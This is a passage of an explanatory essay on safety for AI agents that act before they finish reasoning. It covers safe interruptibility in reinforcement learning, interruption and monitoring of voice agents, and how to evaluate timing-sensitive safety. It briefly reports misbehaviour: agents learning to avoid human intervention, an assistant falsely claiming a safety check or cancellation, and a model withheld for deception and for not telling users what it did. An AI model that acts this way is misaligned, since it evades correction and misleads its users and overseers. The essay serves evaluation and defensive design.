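Here π is the agent's normal behaviour, πᴵᴺᵀ is the behaviour that the interruption imposes, such as standing still, *I*(*h*) indicates whether an interruption is due, and θ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its learned behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again, even as it is repeatedly interrupted and θ rises to 1.

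Whether a learner satisfies this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

A related method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next:

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

If an operator forces a robot to stand still, the learning algorithm Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that came before. Q-learning doesn't, because its estimate uses the best available action even when the operator prevented the robot from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. MIRI (2016), an AI safety institute in Berkeley, called the work a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept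 correction.

The proof leaves out much of what makes real-time agents dangerous. It assumes that the designer has given the agent a correct reward function. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it never makes a mistake it can't recover from. And it covers only what the agent learns in the long run, so it doesn't rule out bad actions before then.

The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation never learns what else it could do there. One schedule in the paper sets θ to 1 − *c*/log(*t*) after *t* steps, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but slows exploration. For a van, it would be better to finish learning in a simulator and then deploy a fixed controller with a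 button that always works.

Most language-model agents don't use Q-learning. Schneider and colleagues, for instance, used a method that compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. If an interrupted attempt scores zero, this training would presumably discourage whatever led to the interruption, including acceptable behaviour. Deleting interrupted attempts from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong note. Developers who train new models on records of deployed agents should therefore label interruptions and check whether the new model has started to avoid situations in which people tend to intervene.

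### Acting while the caller is still talking

Voice agents can now act before the user finishes a sentence. On 15 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company connected GPT‑Live to its Decisions API, so that an app "can act while your user is speaking". The API answers narrow questions that the developer defines. It can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose from a list of options, or score something on a scale. An app can request a new decision each time more of the transcript arrives.

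In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the language-learning company Speak reports that integrating the API cut the time to its app's next action from 1.4 seconds to 0.13. At 150 words a minute, a caller says three or four words in 1.4 seconds and a third of a word in 0.13. If the caller is saying "cancel my appointment reminder", an app this fast can respond to "cancel my appointment" before the caller gets to the last word.

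OpenAI's guide to delegating work from GPT‑Live recognises this risk. It suggests using unfinished speech for speculative lookups, such as checking which appointments are free while the caller is still describing what she wants. It warns that later speech can change the request, and tells developers to discard outdated results, avoid duplicate actions and apply their usual permission and confirmation checks before anything consequential. The developer's application must enforce these safeguards, so connecting a fast decision directly to a payment tool bypasses them.

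Interrupting the assistant may not stop what it is doing. If a caller says "no, stop", GPT‑Live can fall silent while the backend goes on to make the booking. According to the guide, interrupting the conversation leaves backend work running, and so does a guardrail that tells the voice model to stop talking about a request. The application has to cancel the work separately, and should confirm that the cancellation succeeded before telling the caller.

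Fast decisions can also make actions safer. The software company Datadog uses the Decisions API to score the risk of an agent's commands before running them. Datadog reports that the API's 95th-percentile response time is 40 times shorter than that of leading general models, at comparable accuracy, which makes it practical to check each command.

OpenAI has added other checks for agents. In automatic review, added to its Agents API on 30 October, a model approves or denies supported tool requests before they run, based on the intent expressed in the conversation and the risk. Misalignment monitoring for GPT‑6 Astra runs while the agent works and can stop a conversation, but the agent may already have acted by then.

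### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

Starting an action early is worthwhile if the time it saves outweighs the expected harm of having to undo it. Suppose an early start saves the caller 1.5 seconds, and 30% of requests change before the caller finishes. Undoing the action must then be less harmful than 1.5/0.3 = 5 seconds of waiting. Discarding a lookup easily meets that limit and releasing a held appointment probably does, but cancelling a booking after the caller has received a text message about it probably doesn't.

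| If the action was a mistake | Example | When it may run |
|---|---|---|
| The system can discard the result | Looking up free appointments, drafting an email | While the caller is talking |
| The system can undo it before it affects anyone | Holding an appointment for two minutes | Once the request sounds complete |
| The system can undo it, but somebody notices or pays | Booking the appointment | After the reasoning and the safety check |
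| Nobody can reliably undo it | Sending an email, dispatching a medicine | After the reasoning, the check and the caller's confirmation |

Only actions in the first two rows may run before the reasoning ends. This rule should apply even when the model is very confident, since an attacker may have chosen the opening of the request to produce that confidence. The rule also slows an agent very little, because most of its actions are easy to reverse. Anthropic reports that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which suggests that few calls would have to wait for confirmation.

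A designer can apply the rule as follows:

1. **List every action and how to undo it.** Include how long undoing takes and whether it still works if the call drops. If one tool can both read and delete files, split it in two or classify it by the worst thing it can do.
2. **Look for side effects in apparently harmless lookups.** Some credit checks leave a mark on a person's record, opening a link can confirm a subscription, and a query about two medicines may send health information to another company.
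3. **Limit how many early actions can pile up.** One held appointment inconveniences nobody, but an agent that holds twenty has closed the clinic to other patients.
4. **Enforce the classes outside the model.** The software that runs the tools should refuse an action in the last two rows until it has a recorded safety decision for the current version of the request. Instructions in a prompt can help, but they can't guarantee this.
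5. **Number the requests and the actions.** OpenAI recommends giving each action its own ID and each changed request a revision number. If the caller switches from Friday to Thursday, the software can then discard the result for Friday. If a connection fails, it can check whether the booking already exists before trying again.
6. **Connect "stop" to the actions as well as the voice.** It should block any action that hasn't started, cancel those that can still be cancelled, and report the ones that can't.
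7. **Give each deadline a fallback and a latest switching time.** Subtract the time needed to detect the problem, switch and complete the fallback. If the result is shorter than the model's usual reasoning time, the model shouldn't be making that decision live.

AI systems should be allowed to act before they finish reasoning in an emergency, because waiting may be the most harmful option. If a caller says that her child has swallowed some tablets, the assistant should offer to connect her to poison control before it has finished reasoning about the dose. Designers should approve a short list of such protective actions in advance and specify when each one applies, so that the model doesn't have to decide under pressure which rules to break.

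For the caller with two medicines, the assistant can look up both names as soon as she says them. If she also asks for a refill, it can prepare the order while it reasons, but it shouldn't send the order to the pharmacy until the safety check finishes, at about 12.8 seconds, and she confirms the order. If she says "and I'm pregnant" in the meantime, the software should mark the draft as out of date and restart the check.

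## Testing a system that commits early

Most published safety tests score the finished response. When a system talks while it thinks, evaluators also need to know what the caller heard before the response was finished, and when. OpenAI's GPT‑Live is a good example because the company has described its design and published safety scores that leave out nearly everything about timing.

### How GPT‑Live is built

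GPT‑Live‑1, the full-duplex voice model, passes harder tasks to a reasoning model (GPT‑5.5 at launch in July 2026). ChatGPT users can choose Instant, Medium or High reasoning, so the same voice can give answers based on quite different amounts of reasoning. Free users get a smaller version, GPT‑Live‑1 mini.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. When a check finds potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. How much the caller hears before the system intervenes depends on how far ahead of audio playback the check runs, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

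The two models also have separate safety training. OpenAI says delegated work reflects the training of the model that does it. But the opening words come from the voice model, which OpenAI describes as less capable than GPT‑5.5 Thinking. An evaluator should therefore score the first few seconds of a reply separately from the part the reasoning model supplied.

### The published scores

OpenAI compared the new models with those behind its previous voice product, Advanced Voice Mode, on two sets of difficult prompts. The first set came from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the second, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate text prompts about rare or borderline situations, then converted them into speech. The table shows four of the categories for GPT‑Live‑1. Higher is better, and the scores are presumably the share of acceptable responses.

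| Category | Recorded prompts, old model | Recorded prompts, GPT‑Live‑1 | Synthetic prompts, old model | Synthetic prompts, GPT‑Live‑1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The result for illicit behaviour is the most convincing, because the score rose substantially on both synthetic and recorded prompts. The mental health score rose 27 points on synthetic prompts but did not change on recorded ones, and the emotional reliance scores moved in opposite directions on the two sets. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and some users are persistent.

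OpenAI notes that the fall in the emotional reliance score from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because the company doesn't give the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a 16-point loss to a 4-point gain. A 6-point drop wouldn't reach significance with fewer than about 270 prompts. Taken at face value, the drop means the share of unacceptable responses rose by half, from 12% to 18%.

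The comparison also favours the new models, because OpenAI built the recorded set around cases that the old ones handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 90%. OpenAI's selection was evidently much milder, since the old model still scored 0.96 in some categories, but it still favours the new model.

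A test built from old failures is also likely to miss new kinds of failure. Advanced Voice Mode couldn't talk and listen at the same time, so a test built from its failures wouldn't include cases where a system agrees to a request while the user is still speaking.

### What OpenAI doesn't report

The card has no figures for how much unsafe speech a caller hears before an interruption, how long the interruption takes, or how often the system interrupts a harmless conversation. OpenAI's red team, the people who attacked the model before release, tested the model's safety training with the system-level safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the model, but it provides no evidence about the safeguards that are supposed to interrupt unsafe speech.

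The tests with recorded prompts may also have left out timing. OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated it. If the model responded to the transcript instead of the recording, its input didn't include the pauses.

OpenAI tests timing, but not together with safety. For the developer release in September, it reported a 30-point gain over GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. It also tests whether the system makes the right tool calls when a spoken request contains hesitations and self-corrections. Running harmful requests through the same kind of test would fill much of the gap, since LateIntent-Bench found that a pause alone can make some models less safe.

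The scores also cover only one configuration. OpenAI ran the tests with delegation, as in ChatGPT, and gives GPT‑Live‑1 a single score in each category instead of one for each reasoning setting. Developers can pair the voice model with a different reasoning model, including another company's. They also write the instructions that tell the voice model when to ask for help, as OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* explains. A developer who changes the reasoning model or the instructions has a system that OpenAI hasn't tested. For example, an instruction to "answer simple questions yourself" could leave the weaker voice model to decide whether a question about two medicines is simple.

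The voice model has also changed. GPT‑Live‑1.1 has served paying ChatGPT users since 15 October 2026, and OpenAI opened it to developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI says the new model recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Better recognition should help when a caller spells out a drug name or reads a dose from a packet. Following instructions better could help or hurt, depending on whose instructions the model follows. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT‑Live‑1.1, which operators should use as their starting point instead of the July scores.

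### Matched requests and moving facts

A test for a system that commits early should begin with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like those in LateIntent-Bench. The words that reveal whether a request is harmful should arrive at different times. The recordings should use real voices and include background noise.

Misuse is only half of what the pairs should cover. An honest caller can also leave out a fact that changes the answer. For the caller with two medicines, the evaluator can move the same fact through the call:

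| When she says "and I'm pregnant" | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Straight after the question | Take it into account in the answer |
| After a 1.5-second pause | Say nothing about safety during the pause |
| While the assistant is answering | Stop, hold back the queued speech and check again |
| After the answer, before a refill order goes out | Block the order and correct the answer if necessary |

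Each of these needs a control call in which she adds something irrelevant at the same moment, such as "and I'm left-handed". Without these controls, an assistant that frustrates callers by stopping and restarting whenever it hears a new fact would pass every row of the table.

The evaluator should then repeat the whole set with different time budgets. For GPT‑Live, the evaluator can start with its three reasoning settings. Any other system can run at half, full and double its planned budget. The evaluator should plot wrong decisions on harmful and harmless requests as separate curves.

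At least one run should use a slow server. If heavy traffic halves the model's speed, the 12.4-second budget for the two medicines allows 310 tokens of reasoning instead of 620. A system that passes when traffic is light could therefore fail at peak traffic with the same settings.

Testing about 430 harmful requests per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10%. Four timings and three budgets make 12 conditions, or about 10,300 calls if each harmful request is paired with a harmless one. At GPT‑Live‑1's price of $0.05 a minute, one-minute calls would cost around $500, plus the cost of the reasoning model. Writing 430 good pairs would take much more work than running them.

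### Measuring what the caller heard

For each call, the test software should record when every word reached the loudspeaker, when a detector raised a flag and when the sound actually stopped. The time to stop is then

$$T=(t_{\text{flag}}-t_{\text{harm}})+(t_{\text{silence}}-t_{\text{flag}})$$

where *t*₍harm₎ is the moment the caller hears the first harmful word. Suppose she hears it at 8.0 seconds, the detector flags it at 9.2 and the voice stops at 10.0. The time to stop is two seconds, and at 150 words a minute the exposure is about five words. A better detector could remove up to 1.2 seconds of that. The other 0.8 comes from the audio queue or the network, so somebody has to fix the software that stops the sound.

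If the detector checks text before the system speaks it, the first bracket can be negative. The system then has a chance to stop before the caller hears anything harmful.

The average time a system takes to stop a harmful answer can mislead, because it leaves out the harmful answers that the system never stopped. A detector that catches only blatant cases will look fast. A better measure is the share of all harmful answers that the system stopped within, say, one, three and ten seconds.

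In the following invented figures, two systems have the same final score on 1,000 harmful requests but give callers very different amounts of harmful material.

| Invented results | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before any harmful words | 900 | 900 |
| Stopped partway | 80 | 80 |
| Answered in full | 20 | 20 |
| **Final safety score** | **98%** | **98%** |
| Average harmful words heard before a stop | 4 | 60 |
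| Average time to stop | 1.6 s | 24 s |
| Stopped answers that already contained a usable instruction | 2 | 45 |
| **Safety score counting what callers heard** | **97.8%** | **93.5%** |

The final score counts every stopped answer as a success, even if it had already given the user something usable. When those usable answers are counted as harmful help, System A helped with 22 harmful requests and System B with 65, about three times as many.

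Even A's average of four words could include a few much longer answers. A would have the same average if it stopped 76 answers after one word and the other four after 61. Evaluators should therefore publish the worst cases as well as the average. A person also has to listen to those cases and judge whether the caller got anything usable, since a word count can't distinguish a vague introduction from a dose.

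### False stops and retractions

The harmless calls in the pairs show how often the system stops people who have done nothing wrong. These calls are unusually hard cases, so the evaluator should add ordinary calls to estimate the rate in normal use. The evaluator should also count each kind of intervention separately, because a brief spoken warning is a nuisance to someone researching a crime novel, while ending the call on someone in distress may do real harm, even if the detector was right that the conversation was risky.

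Retractions are harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and later withdraws 80 of the wrong answers and 40 correct ones. Its retraction rate is 1.2%. A second assistant also gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong but withdraws only 20, all of them wrong. Its rate of 0.2% looks better, and it never unsettles a caller by withdrawing a correct answer, but it leaves 80 callers with bad advice, compared with 20 for the first.

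So the evaluator needs three numbers alongside the rate: the share of wrong answers that the system corrected, the share of retractions that were justified, and how long each wrong answer stood. The last one affects the time budget. The 12.4 seconds for the two medicines was based on the assumption that 90% of corrections would arrive before the caller acted. If tests show that only 60% do, the same formula gives about 15.2 seconds.

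A voice model that keeps talking while another model reasons can also misreport that reasoning, for example by saying "I've checked, and that's fine" before the reasoning model has returned anything. An evaluator can test for this by delaying the reasoning model, making it fail, or having it answer an outdated request, then counting how often the assistant claims a check that didn't happen. Related tests exist for text models. The model safety part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users", followed by "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The same approach should extend to actions, by checking whether the assistant ever says "I've cancelled it" while the booking is still going through.

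### Results that should block a release

The operator should write down the limits before running the tests, because almost any result can look tolerable once a launch date is close. Some limits depend on the product. These failures should block any release:

1. The system carries out an irreversible action before it has a recorded safety decision and the user's confirmation. One case is enough, since the software outside the model is supposed to make this impossible.
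2. Speech or text keeps reaching the user for longer after a stop signal than the design allows.
3. The system is acceptably safe when requests arrive without a pause, but clearly less safe when the revealing words come late.
4. The assistant claims to have finished a safety check, or cancelled an action, when it hasn't.
5. Exposure to the most dangerous material could plausibly exceed the operator's limit. A clean result on 300 requests isn't much comfort here, because the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.
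6. The logs don't allow anyone to reconstruct what the user heard and when. Without that, the exposure figures are guesses.

If a system makes slightly too many false stops or replies slowly, that is usually a reason to fix it or limit its use. But a medical phone line that hangs up on frightened callers should stay closed.

GPT‑Live‑1's score on emotional reliance falls in between. A non-significant result shouldn't count as a pass when the test may have been too small to detect a serious decline. A better rule would require evidence that the new model is no more than, say, 5 percentage points worse than the old one. If both models truly score 0.88, a test would need about 520 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of providing that evidence. Until the evidence exists, an operator could release the model for restaurant bookings but not for companionship.

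Developers sometimes stop a launch over results like these. OpenAI planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in October 2026, but withheld it after internal tests showed that it was more prone to deception and didn't always tell users what it had done. This account is from *OpenAI отказалась выпускать GPT-6.1 Astra из-за проблем с безопасностью*, a Russian report by Говорит Москва that cites The Wall Street Journal.

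### Testing after release

Some problems will appear only once people use the system. In its safety results for GPT‑5.1, OpenAI says that tests before release concentrate on conversations close to the worst case, while live measurements can show how common a problem is and detect changes in how people behave. Live measurements are especially useful for emotional reliance, which may build up over weeks of calls that each seem fine. When OpenAI launched GPT‑Live, it planned to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term.

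Live monitoring doesn't reveal the harmful answers a system missed, because the system's logs record only the answers it stopped. To find the missed ones, people have to review calls that raised no alarm, with users' permission. If one call in 10,000 contains such an answer, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain none. Reviewers should therefore also pick out calls with warning signs that don't depend on the detector, such as a user who rings back within a minute, asks the assistant to repeat a dose, or complains afterwards.

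Each new voice model, reasoning model or set of instructions is a reason to run the matched requests again. OpenAI has said it will keep updating the model behind GPT‑Live in ChatGPT, so the model can change without the user doing anything. Developers who choose their own reasoning model can at least decide when to switch, and can send a small share of calls to the new version to compare its stops and corrections with those of the old one.
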